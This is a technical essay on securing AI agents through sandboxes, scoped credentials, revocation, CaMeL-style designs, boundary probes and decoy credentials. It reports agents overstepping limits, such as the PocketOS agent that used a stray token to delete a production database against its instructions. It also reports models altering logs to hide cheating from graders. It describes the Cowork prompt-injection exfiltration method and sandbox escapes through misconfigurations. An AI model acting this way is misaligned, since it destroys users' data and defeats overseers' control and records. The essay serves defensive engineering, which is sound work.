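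NVIDIA would not let the agent change these files even with the user's approval, and expects the user to edit them by hand. It would allow exceptions for some other files and connections, but only with a new approval each time. Claude Code's option to approve a domain permanently is more convenient, but a mistaken approval then stays in force in later sessions.

NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the project folder but does not list it as mandatory. The network rule makes it less dangerous for the agent to read a key, but the agent could still copy the key into a file that the developer later publishes. NVIDIA also recommends clearing the sandbox regularly, because code and secrets accumulate in one that lasts for months.

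### What an allowlist permits

An allowlist names the destinations a program may contact, but the program can then use whatever functions those destinations offer. If A is the list, the program's capabilities are

C(A) = F(h₁) ∪ F(h₂) ∪ … ∪ F(hₙ)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the permitted hosts, F(h) is the set of everything the program can do through host h with any account it has credentials for, and ∪ denotes the union of these sets. Operators usually review the list of hosts, but the danger comes from what the program can do through them.

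Claude Cowork had this problem when it launched. Its allowlist included Anthropic's API, which programs use to access Claude, because Cowork cannot work without it. The API also lets customers upload files. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) notes that the allowlist was meant to help protect users against data theft through prompt injection.

Two days after Cowork's launch in January 2026, researchers at the security company PromptArmor showed how an attacker could get files past its proxy, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. The user places a document from the attacker in the folder that Cowork can read. Tiny white text in the document contains instructions for Claude and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. When the user asks Cowork to work with the document, Claude follows the instructions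 and uploads one of the user's other files using the attacker's key. The proxy allows the upload because Anthropic's API is on its list of permitted destinations. The attacker then collects the file from their account.

The sandbox enforced its rules correctly, and the user approved nothing during the attack. The attack worked against both Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, and a smaller model. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying flaw in the claude.ai chat service, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

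Anthropic could not remove the API from the list, so it restricted what Cowork could do there. A new proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts traffic to the API. It passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for the session, so it rejects requests with an attacker's key. It also blocks certain request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. In the formula, A stays the same and F(h) becomes smaller.

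The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. But a program that took full control of the virtual machine might be able to alter or bypass the proxy, which would then fail Anderson's requirement that the check be tamper-proof.

Other permitted services need the same scrutiny. GitLab's agent sandbox has an optional list of more than 100 recommended domains for code hosting, package downloads and cloud storage. The list is off by default, and GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* warns that an agent could use these domains to send data out. An attacker can open an account with several of these services as easily as with Anthropic. An agent can also escape through a flaw in a permitted service, as OpenAI's agents did through a package proxy in the July 2026 intrusion.

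Even the check on destinations can be weak. Claude Code's standard proxy relies on the host name a program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to give an approved name and reach a different host. An operator can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, and Sandlock can then allow, for example, downloads from one part of a site while refusing uploads. But decryption also exposes any passwords in the traffic to the proxy, so the operator has to protect the proxy too.

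### Failures around the sandbox

Anthropic had itself built the allowlist proxy that failed in the Cowork case. The company contrasts it with gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors, which skilled attackers have tested for years. One company's experience does not rule out undiscovered flaws in the standard tools, but it is a good reason to write as little new security software as possible and to spend most of the review time on that software.

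Small mistakes in such software can undo a limit. For example, Cowork has to follow symbolic links, which are files that redirect a program to another location, before it checks whether a path is permitted. Otherwise, a link inside the permitted folder can give access to a file outside it.

A sandbox or trust prompt also cannot help if dangerous code runs before it takes effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of this kind about Claude Code. In the simplest case, a developer copied a repository to review someone's changes. The repository's settings file contained a hook with an attacker's command. Claude Code read the file as it started and ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three problems by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before reading the project's settings.

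Some AI agents keep working unsandboxed when their sandbox cannot start. GitLab's agents run automated jobs, called flows, in a sandbox based on software that Anthropic published. If that software is missing or lacks the operating-system privileges it needs, the flow runs without the sandbox by default. GitLab writes a warning to the job's log, but the file limits and network rules no longer apply, so the agent can contact any destination that the machine running the job can reach. Claude Code also shows a warning and continues without a sandbox by default, although administrators can make it stop instead.

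Security engineers call this failing open. It is more dangerous when the same start-up failure recurs on every run. A project whose container image lacks the sandbox software will run every flow unprotected, perhaps for months, and an administrator who has configured an allowlist may believe it is in force.

GitLab now lets administrators require the sandbox, so that a flow fails if the sandbox cannot start. The requirement has a gap because it checks for the sandbox command in the job, but a project that supplies its own container image or set-up script controls which program that command runs. GitLab recommends a firewall on the machine that runs the job, which would limit the job's connections even without the sandbox. CrowdStrike's process sandbox does not start if its configuration fails to load.

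Refusing to run also has drawbacks, as does a working sandbox that blocks something necessary. In June 2026, GitLab changed its agents' default configuration, and flows in new projects stopped starting. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) attributes the failure to the sandbox's proxy, which did not support a type of connection that the new configuration needed. A company whose daily work depends on agents will be tempted to let them run without a sandbox during such a fault. That may be acceptable for an agent that can read only public code, but the coding agent holds the production password, and a failed job would do much less harm than the loss of the customer table.

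### What isolation hides

Cowork's virtual machine also hides the agent's programs from endpoint-detection software, which many companies install on staff computers to look for signs of an attack, such as a program opening many files or starting an unusual process. The virtual machine appears to this software as a single hypervisor process.

Cowork's event logs may be enough to reconstruct a mistake, but they do not help a security team interrupt an attack, and some companies require live visibility on every computer. Anthropic advises other developers to expect this objection early.

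An operator can regain some visibility by recording activity at the sandbox boundary. CrowdStrike's supervisor runs outside the process sandbox and logs each network event and each decision to allow or refuse an action in a file that the agent cannot change. In the Cowork attack, a log of destinations alone would have shown an ordinary connection to Anthropic. The log would have revealed the theft only if it had also recorded which account received the file.

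## Permission design: limits on credentials, tools and data

A sandbox determines which files an agent can open and which servers it can contact, while a credential determines what the agent can do once it reaches a server. If an agent holds a key that can delete the production database, and the sandbox lets it contact the service that accepts the key, the sandbox will not block the deletion.

### The PocketOS deletion

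PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and customer records. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that in April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups with a single request to Railway, which hosted them. The nine-second figure comes from PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

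According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It found that a credential did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway the command. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent's standing instructions forbade destructive commands on the code repository unless the user asked for them, but nothing enforced this.

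*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. It also explains that this was possible because the token had account scope, the widest Railway offers, which gave access to everything the customer had in every workspace.

Crane and Railway disagree about whose fault this was. Crane says every Railway token has full powers and nothing warned him when he created this one. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, such as staging. He concedes that setup did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Crane also wants tokens limited by operation. A token limited to the production environment can still do anything there, which is far more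 power than changing a domain name requires.

A sandbox could have helped only if someone had configured it with this token in mind. Blocking all connections to Railway would have stopped the deletion, but an agent that deploys software there needs the connection. Hiding the file from the agent would also have worked, but someone would have had to remember that it held a token.

### Least privilege

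PocketOS's domain token violated least privilege, one of the principles for designing secure systems in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). As Zhang, Su and colleagues explain it in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025), a program should hold only the rights it needs and lose any extra right after use. The token failed both requirements because it could delete databases and stayed on disk, still valid, where any later program could find it.

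*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which the principle applies to an agent: the tools it can see, whether the current step needs a tool, the details of each call, the data that comes back, and what it passes on to sub-agents. Suppose the coding agent has to fix a failing test. It doesn't need an email tool, and it needs the database tool only while it runs the test, and only for the test database. The database results can leave out customers' names, and a sub-agent that only runs the tests doesn't need permission to edit code.

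Few organisations limit permissions to what is needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Companies have avoided much of the harm this could cause, partly because people and scripts seldom use their spare permissions. Agents may use them more often. In another study the paper cites, 6 of 11 models chose a tool with more privilege than the task required in over 30% of cases.

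### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse access it needs if someone without that access can direct it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler permission to write to a system folder so that it could record usage statistics there. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same folder. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

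Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission to write to the folder, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because some users had good reasons to write to that folder and it held other sensitive files besides the billing file. His remedy was the capability, a kind of unforgeable ticket that identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would hand the compiler a ticket for the output file, but could not hand over a ticket for the billing file without having one.

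The coding agent becomes a confused deputy if it reads a bug report in which a stranger asks it to paste the configuration file into a reply, because the agent can open that file and the stranger cannot. Capabilities alone do not fix this as neatly as they fixed the compiler. Tymshare's programmers could write the compiler so that it always used the user's ticket for debugging output, but a language model chooses at each step which of its credentials to use, and the bug report is part of the text that influences that choice. Something outside the model therefore has to prevent the agent from using the developer's authority to carry out the stranger's request.

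The same problem arises between agents. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, compare it with attacks on Android phones in which an app without permission to see the user's location gets it through the settings app, which has permission. An agent without payroll access can likewise request payroll data from an agent that has it. This weakens the rule that delegation can only narrow access, because a sub-agent with properly reduced permissions may still get the access it was denied by asking an agent with broader permissions.

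### The task is unknown when access is granted

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set needed to carry out the user's request, but they acknowledge that nobody usually knows this set in advance. In a GitHub example from Parkinson and colleagues, an agent that has to summarise one project's open issues needs two read-only tools on that project. But a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, on every project its user can open. A token restricted to reading the one project would fit this task, but it would be too narrow if the user then asked the agent to fix the code or work on another project.

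A company could use software to predict which permissions an agent needs for each request. Noyan (2026) tested this in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, using 600 requests to an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email. Each department had a fixed maximum set of permissions. Before the agent started work on a new request, a small language model trained on 500 of the requests granted only the permissions it predicted the agent would need.

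Noyan gave the riskiest permissions a weight of 3 and the safest a weight of 1, and measured how much of the total weight each control removed. The departmental ceilings removed 27.9%, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. The gap suggests that a role is a poor guide to which permissions a task needs. But the score also rises when a system removes permissions the task requires, and 21% of the test requests lost at least one of these. Noyan had decided beforehand that a company could not realistically enforce the system unless this figure was below 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, wrongly withheld permissions in 11% of cases, but granted unnecessary ones in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model.

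The classifier also relies on the task description being accurate, so a manipulated description would lead it to grant too much access. And it controls only the credentials that the company issues through it. It would have withheld production access from an agent with a staging task, but the PocketOS agent used a token that was already on the disk.

### Narrower and shorter-lived credentials

The most direct improvement is a credential that covers one task and then expires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying permissions to the current task rather than to a permanent agent identity. Railway now steers agents towards a connection that uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on the disk. The customer logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects to share. Expiry helps protect against stolen and forgotten keys,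 but a credential's scope matters more than its lifetime, because an agent can do a great deal of damage in the first nine seconds of a one-hour token.

Operators can also withhold the key from the agent. The agent sends its request without a key to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the request, attaches the key, forwards the request to the service and returns the answer with the key removed. An attacker who takes over the agent can't steal the key, but the agent can still misuse it through the proxy. The proxy therefore has to check the operation as well as the destination, because one that had attached PocketOS's token to any request addressed to Railway would have forwarded the deletion too.

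Read-only access is a sensible default because reading cannot destroy anything, and in the GitHub example it would remove 16 of the 40 tools. It does much less to prevent leaks, so Parkinson and colleagues, who weight reading at 1, writing at 3 and changing settings or permissions at 9, treat the sensitivity of the data separately. The restriction also has to be built into the credential or the service. Cursor advertises a mode in which the agent may only read until the user approves a plan, but Crane says that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in enforcing that mode.

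Designers can hide tools from a model as well as refuse its requests to use them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool the model can see as authority it already holds, and proposes revealing a high-risk tool only once the task requires it. Parkinson and colleagues instead propose rationing access through a budget that refills over time. An agent would start with little access and draw on the budget to borrow more, within limits set by its owner. It would see how much of the budget each option uses and could return access it no longer needed. The proposal is untested, and they point out that a model has no inherent reason to save its budget, so separate software has to enforce the budget.

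### Revocation after each subtask

Even a token scoped to its task may grant more access than the agent needs for most of the task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a system that withdraws access as soon as the step that needed it ends. In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it over into a second. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it requests the second file, Portico checks the request against a contract written before the run. If the contract allows it, the agent receives a temporary handle, a reference that works only for that file and that kind of action. Portico cancels the handle once the tests pass.

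The agent cannot extend its access by claiming that it still has work to do. Portico accepts only trusted events, such as the result of a test that Portico started or a decision by an authenticated person. The agent may retain the file's name after the handle is gone, but it cannot open the file without a new grant.

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same access at the same times but never withdrew it. Both completed the tasks equally well. When the agent later tried to reuse the expired access, Portico blocked it in all 10 runs and the other version allowed it in all 10. This result follows almost directly from the design, so it shows that the mechanism works but doesn't measure how often agents would reuse old access on their own.

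In a broader comparison of 17 scenarios with tempting but forbidden resources within reach, agents with full access broke the contract in every run. With a general sandbox, they still broke it in 86% of runs, because the sandbox could not distinguish a file the task required from neighbouring files. Portico had no violations in 85 runs. In a second set of tasks, which required agents to go beyond their initial access, the success rate was 97% with full access, 87% with Portico and 21% when agents could not request more access. Portico's rules and the scoring came from the same contracts, which favours Portico. In practice, somebody also has to write a good contract for each kind of task. On real software projects, agents finished noticeably fewer runs when access was withdrawn too early. In one set of 42 runs, agents under Portico finished 31, while agents that kept their grants finished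 all 42.

Researchers have not agreed on how to compare such designs, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that they should report wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. The results below come from different tests, so they show the price of each design better than they rank them:

| Design | Security result | Effect on tasks |
|---|---|---|
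| Noyan's ceilings and classifier | Removed 84.4% of risk-weighted permissions | 21% of requests lacked a permission they needed |
| Portico without further grants | No forbidden actions | 21% success, against 97% with full access |
| Portico with temporary grants | No forbidden actions | 87% success, against 97% with full access |
| SEAgent, which labels agents and tools and applies fixed rules to the flow between them | No successful attacks of the kinds tested | About the same success as an unprotected agent |
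| IsolateGPT, which gives each tool its own isolated model | Vulnerable to instructions planted in a reference database | Success fell by up to 34% |

Ji and colleagues developed SEAgent and tested both it and IsolateGPT, so the last two rows need independent confirmation. SEAgent's rules also depend on someone labelling every agent and tool correctly. Another system, Progent, falls between these designs and Noyan's. According to Parkinson and colleagues, it can narrow an agent's policy automatically during a task but needs approval to widen it. A mistake in the automatic step can therefore remove useful access but cannot grant more.

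### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. An agent that can read private data, read content from untrusted sources and communicate with the outside has everything an attacker needs to steal the data. This combination is called the "lethal trifecta". Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case in which instructions in a public GitHub project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them. The agent had permission for each step, but removing any one of the three abilities would have stopped the attack.

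A rule known as the Agents Rule of Two therefore allows an agent at most two of the three in one session. It defines the third more broadly, so that it includes changing things as well as sending messages. Parkinson and colleagues enforce the rule through the price of access, which they multiply by

s = 1 / (1 − k/3)

Here k is the number of the three properties that the session has acquired. The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. With all three it would be infinite, so the software refuses the request. k never falls during a session, even after the agent gives up the access, because the text it has read stays in its context. If the coding agent has read a stranger's bug report and then opened the customer file, it cannot send anything out until somebody starts a new session with an empty context.

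The rule makes agents less useful if their job needs all three. An email assistant, for example, reads strangers' messages, searches private correspondence and sends replies. Noyan tested similar rules by deriving forbidden combinations from the invented company's policy and checking for them before each task began. The checks had no measurable effect when added to the classifier. Without the classifier, they removed 11.5 to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments, but blocked 6 to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. He concludes that software has to check combinations while the agent works and distinguish more finely between permissions.

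The Rule of Two defends against attackers but offers little protection against an agent's own mistakes. Neither account of the PocketOS deletion suggests that the agent had read hostile text. If it had only access to private data and the ability to change things, it would have complied with the rule.

### CaMeL

When a task needs all three abilities, a designer can try to stop untrusted text from influencing what the agent does. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, does this by separating control flow (which steps the agent takes and in what order) from the data that passes through those steps.

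Suppose a user asks an agent to read a supplier's latest invoice and pay it. One model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program that opens the invoice, extracts the amount and pays the supplier on file. An interpreter runs the program, using a second model to read the invoice. The second model has no tools and can only return the amount. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the agent doesn't send the email, because the program has no step that sends email and the second model cannot add one.

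The invoice can still state a false amount, so the interpreter records where each value came from, and fixed rules determine how the program may use it. For example, a rule could require a person to approve any payment over $500 if the figure came from an outside document. CaMeL addresses Hardy's problem directly, because the supplier's text no longer controls how the program uses the user's authority. It provides no protection if the user's own request is harmful, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

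On AgentDojo, a public set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL stops nearly all the injected instructions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports similar task success for a related system, TACIT, which blocked every attack but one. The test counted that one as a success for the attacker because the agent, after booking the hotel the user wanted, quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's hotel. TACIT uses a single model in an ordinary loop, so it avoids CaMeL's split between two models.

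*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports holes in CaMeL's defences. In its own tests on banking tasks, some kinds of task were impossible unless the designer relaxed the rules. Writing the whole plan in advance also becomes difficult when the agent has to operate a normal computer screen, because the plan has to provide for whatever might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

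Adoption of CaMeL has been slow. Sophos writes that no version is ready for production and that no mainstream agent harness includes one. Companies have adopted parts of the idea. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company's Agent Framework can label each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carry the labels through tool calls. Google cites CaMeL as a partial inspiration for a feature in its Chrome browser, in which a second model checks the browsing agent's proposed actions. According to Google Cloud, that model sees only a description of each action, so content from a hostile web page cannot reach it directly. But the second model can still misjudge an action in a way that CaMeL's interpreter cannot. Chrome also restricts the agent to websites that are relevant to the task.

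### Limiting the damage after a mistake

However well a company chooses permissions, an agent will sometimes need one that it can misuse. The service that receives the request can then make the mistake reversible. Railway already did this on its website, where it waited 48 hours before erasing a deleted volume's data in case the customer changed their mind. The agent used Railway's API, which erased the data immediately.

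Railway knew about the difference. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked for help after losing a volume through the same interface on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. After the PocketOS case, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

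Delayed deletion works only if somebody notices the deletion in time. A 48-hour window that opens on a Friday afternoon closes before most staff return on Monday. Delayed deletion also fails if the agent's credential can shorten the window or permanently erase the data, and it doesn't protect against leaks.

A service can also stage changes, collecting them and applying none until somebody has reviewed the whole set. Railway's website lets customers inspect a list of proposed changes and discard any of them before deployment. Reviewing one list takes less attention than answering a prompt for every command, but the agent must not be able to give the final approval. Crane would likewise require confirmation through another channel, such as a text message, because an agent can easily type the word "DELETE" into a box.

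For payments, which nobody can reliably reverse, the equivalent is a spending cap. The bank or card issuer is a good place to set it, because the cap then applies even if the agent bypasses its own harness.

Backups protect data only if the agent's credential cannot reach them. Railway stored customer-visible backups with the volume they backed up, and the command that deleted PocketOS's database also removed them from view. The newest other copy that Crane could find was three months old, so his customers spent a Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters. If PocketOS had kept a nightly copy in an account the token could not access, it could have restored the database itself and lost at most a day of bookings.

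### Whose identity the agent should use

The agent's request looked the same to Railway's servers as one from the customer or the customer's own scripts. Railway could not have applied a stricter rule to agents, because the token did not show that an agent was using it. This is one reason to give every agent its own identity and permissions, which Parkinson and colleagues say industry guidance recommends. A company can then see in its logs what the agent did and cut off the agent's access without locking out an employee.

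An agent that has its own identity and serves a whole company tends to need the combined permissions of everyone it serves. Any employee could then use it to get the payroll, even without permission to see it. This design makes the agent a confused deputy, a program that less privileged users can get to misuse its access. The alternative is for the agent to act with its user's permissions, as the AWS and SANS specialists recommend for retrieving records.

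An agent that inherits its user's permissions can have more access than its task requires. A database administrator's agent, for example, can do everything the administrator can, even when its task is to book a meeting room. Noyan points out that an attacker who has compromised an agent can wait for a highly privileged user to give it a task.

The two sides are mostly guarding against different failures, and a company can combine their rules. If U is the set of actions the user may take, A the set that the company allows this agent, and T the set that the task requires, the agent's permissions for the task should be

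P = U ∩ A ∩ T

An action is then allowed only if it is in all three sets. The payroll request fails if the employee may not see the payroll, and the administrator's agent cannot delete a database while booking a room. The credential should name both the agent and the user, so that the logs show which agent acted and for whom. Agents that run overnight with no user present have no U, so only A and T limit them. T is still a prediction, with error rates like those Noyan measured, so A has to be narrow enough for the company to accept the damage when the prediction is wrong.

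## Monitoring reach and effects

An agent's permissions can widen without anyone intending it, and a company may learn that a limit has failed only when data goes missing. The company can look for both problems without judging the agent's conduct. It can track what the agent can reach, test whether the limits work, and watch the resources the agent could damage. At the coding company, this means checking which accounts can open the production database and whether rows are disappearing from the customer table.

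### Tracking what an agent can reach

A permission-use audit compares the permissions an agent holds with those it has used:

Unused = G − U

Here G is the set of permissions granted, and U is the set used during a chosen period. If the coding agent has 12 permissions and used five of them in the last 90 days, the other seven are candidates for removal. Sonrai Security's *AI & Agentic Risk Posture Assessment* (2026), a sample of the audits the company sells, lists permissions nobody has ever used and accounts that still have full permissions after at least 90 days of dormancy.

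An unused permission may still be necessary, for example if the agent restores a backup once a year. An agent can also use a permission it never needed, as the PocketOS agent did when it deleted the database. An auditor therefore needs an estimate of what each task requires to compare with the logs. A classifier like Noyan's could supply that estimate, but the auditor would have to allow for its errors.

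*SkillScope* (2026) searches for excess privilege in agent skills, add-on packages that extend what an agent can do. Its figures imply confirmed cases in about 6,600 skills, a third of them in the "tools" category. The main source of excess privilege was the skills' plain-language instructions, so an audit of only their code would miss much of the problem.

Permissions also change after an audit. In configuration drift, a system's settings gradually move away from the approved ones. AWS notes that new tools and data sources extend an agent's reach, and recommends testing agents both before launch and throughout their use. According to OpenAI, accidental security gaps often come from human error or from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.

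Suppose the coding company keeps its agent's network allowlist in a project file, as GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* describes. On Monday, a developer adds the internal package store to the list because the tests need a library from it. The store accepts uploads from any machine that can connect to it. On Thursday, the operations team sets the production servers to install the newest version of every package in the store.

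| Changes in force | Agent can upload to the store | Production installs from the store automatically | Agent can run code in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | No |
| Monday's only | Yes | No | No |
| Thursday's only | No | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each reviewer sees a harmless change. To catch the combination, software has to rebuild the graph of connections after every change and work out

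New reach = Reach_after(x) − Reach_before(x)

Here x is the agent. After Thursday's change, the result contains the production servers and everything they can open, including the customer table. The check has to run even though the operations team did not change the agent.

One person's edit can also affect agents that other people start. A GitLab project's agent settings can include a set-up script, which runs with the permissions of whoever starts the agent, regardless of who wrote the script. GitLab warns that this script runs outside the sandbox and can access that user's access token. Under GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, agents may always use a tool that has no rule, so adding a tool widens their access by default, even if nobody edits a rule. However, if the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, agents get no tools.

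### Testing whether the limits hold

A policy file limits an agent only if the right software reads it, applies it on the machine where the agent runs and covers every route. For example, GitLab's allowlist has no effect when the sandbox fails to start and the job continues without it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open, and neither company noticed until July, although the earliest incidents date from April. Monitors can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report, mentions a classifier gap that Anthropic had overlooked for eleven months.

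A boundary probe is a small program that attempts something the policy forbids and raises an alarm if it succeeds. Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* gives a script to run inside the sandbox. The script requests a harmless internal address set up by an administrator for the test, and should get no answer within three seconds. It then tries to reach the address where cloud machines get their credentials, without requesting any credentials. Other probes could try to create a file outside the project folder or delete a dummy record with the agent's credential.

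A failed request does not prove that the limit works, because the test server might be down. The tester should therefore also contact the server from outside the sandbox, where the request should succeed. The probe has to start the same way as the agent, with the same account and settings, or it may test a different sandbox.

If a limit fails at a random moment and probes run every T hours, the failure lasts T/2 hours on average before a probe finds it, or 12 hours with a daily probe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside testers, including checking the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation.

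Fixed probes cover only the routes someone thought to list. Anthropic therefore also wants testers to have the model study the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, without internet access and under close human supervision. When the company searched its recent evaluations, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

OpenAI recommends continuously running red-team agents to test security invariants, properties that should always hold, such as "no test workload can reach the internet". A successful attack shows that the property doesn't hold, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that it does. Anderson's panel made the same observation about human experts.

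Some limits need more frequent tests than others. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale for rating them:

- 0: nothing enforces the limit.
- 1: the sandboxed program can ignore it.
- 2: the program cannot bypass it from inside, but an operator can reconfigure it.
- 3: the kernel enforces it and nobody can undo it once it applies.
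- 4: the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox.

Limits rated 2 probably need the most frequent probes, because a routine settings change can undo them. The project behind the scale has rated 26 products and supplies a probe for checking the ratings, but it based nearly all of them on documentation rather than hands-on tests.

### Watching the affected resources

An agent's transcript is the record of its messages, reasoning and tool calls. Databases, networks and login services have their own logs, which can reveal different things:

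| Signal | What it reveals | What the transcript may show |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound data volume | How much data left, and where it went | Only that the agent ran a script |
| Deletions | Which records disappeared, and when | The command and the agent's reason for it |
| New accounts | Access that could outlast the agent's original credential | The request, unless a script or another agent made it |
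| Credential use | Which key opened which service | Where the agent found the key |
| Denied requests | Something tried to cross a limit | Whether the task needed it |
| Use of a decoy credential | Someone tried a key that opens nothing | Why the agent tried it |

New administrator accounts are a particularly useful signal because few tasks require an agent to create one. OpenAI removed 22 such accounts, all created by its models, in its response to the July 2026 break-in. Denied requests are more ambiguous. NVIDIA suggests starting its OpenShell sandbox with a minimal policy, observing which destinations it blocks, and adding the ones that are missing. This is a practical way to learn what an agent needs, but an operator who adds every blocked destination will also approve any that an attacker wanted.

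A transcript is incomplete if it does not record the actions of a script the agent starts. It can also be false if the agent alters it. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read, which is a good reason to store logs where the agent cannot write.

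The agent may also be sincerely mistaken. In one of the incidents Anthropic reported, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, after reasoning that the registry was part of a simulation. PyPI's security systems could remove the package without any information about Claude's beliefs, but they took about an hour, and 15 computers ran the code in that time.

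### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake key that triggers an alarm when someone uses it. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with formalising the wider idea of honeytokens, which also include fake accounts, files and database records. Juels and Rivest later applied the idea to password files. A thief who steals and cracks a file containing decoys cannot tell them from the real passwords, and logging in with a decoy alerts the server. Since no legitimate task should need a decoy, false alarms ought to be rare even when attacks are rare.

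Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys on small language models attacking an invented records service. At first, the service leaked a real key through a debugging page and had decoys elsewhere. The attacking model ignored the decoys, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. This happened in both decoy arrangements, with one session each. Ghifiardi then closed the leak and, in a third of the next 60 sessions, put a decoy key in its place:

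| Set-up | Agent exported the records | System cut off the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leak left open | 20 of 20 sessions | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed, decoy key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All the measured prevention came from closing the leak, and the decoy only made it possible to identify and cut off the attacker. Because the samples were small, the true success rate with the leak closed could still be as high as about 16%. Ghifiardi also told the agents where to look, so the experiment did not test whether they would have found the decoy on their own.

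In a later run, a legitimate agent that had the correct key in its prompt visited the debugging page, used the decoy key instead and lost its access. People who know their job would rarely do this, so decoy use is weaker evidence of an attack when the client is an agent. Ghifiardi recommends narrow, easily reversed responses, such as blocking that client for 15 minutes.

A decoy's usefulness also depends on where it is placed. A decoy token in PocketOS's files could have raised an alarm before the deletion, but only if the agent had tried it before the real one. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) puts decoys in the text the model reads and keeps the real credentials in the software that runs its tools, so the tools still work and a decoy in the agent's output reveals a leak. The design does not cover credentials that the agent passes in the structured arguments of a tool call. Attackers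 can also adapt, and *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites work in which attacking agents skip computers they suspect are decoys.

### From alarm to containment

The guidance that specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute published in September 2026 includes a measure of how quickly an organisation closes a gap. Help Net Security reports that they call it "attack surface minutes", the time for which a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it:

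M = t_contained − t_opened

Suppose Thursday's change at the coding company takes effect at 9:00, a check finds the new path at 9:40, and staff close it at 9:50. The exposure is 50 minutes whether or not the agent used the path, so the measure includes gaps that have not yet caused harm.

Fifty minutes can be far too long. The Cloud Security Alliance cites a November 2025 attack, observed by the security company Sysdig, in which someone used leaked credentials and a language model to gain full control of an AWS account in eight minutes.

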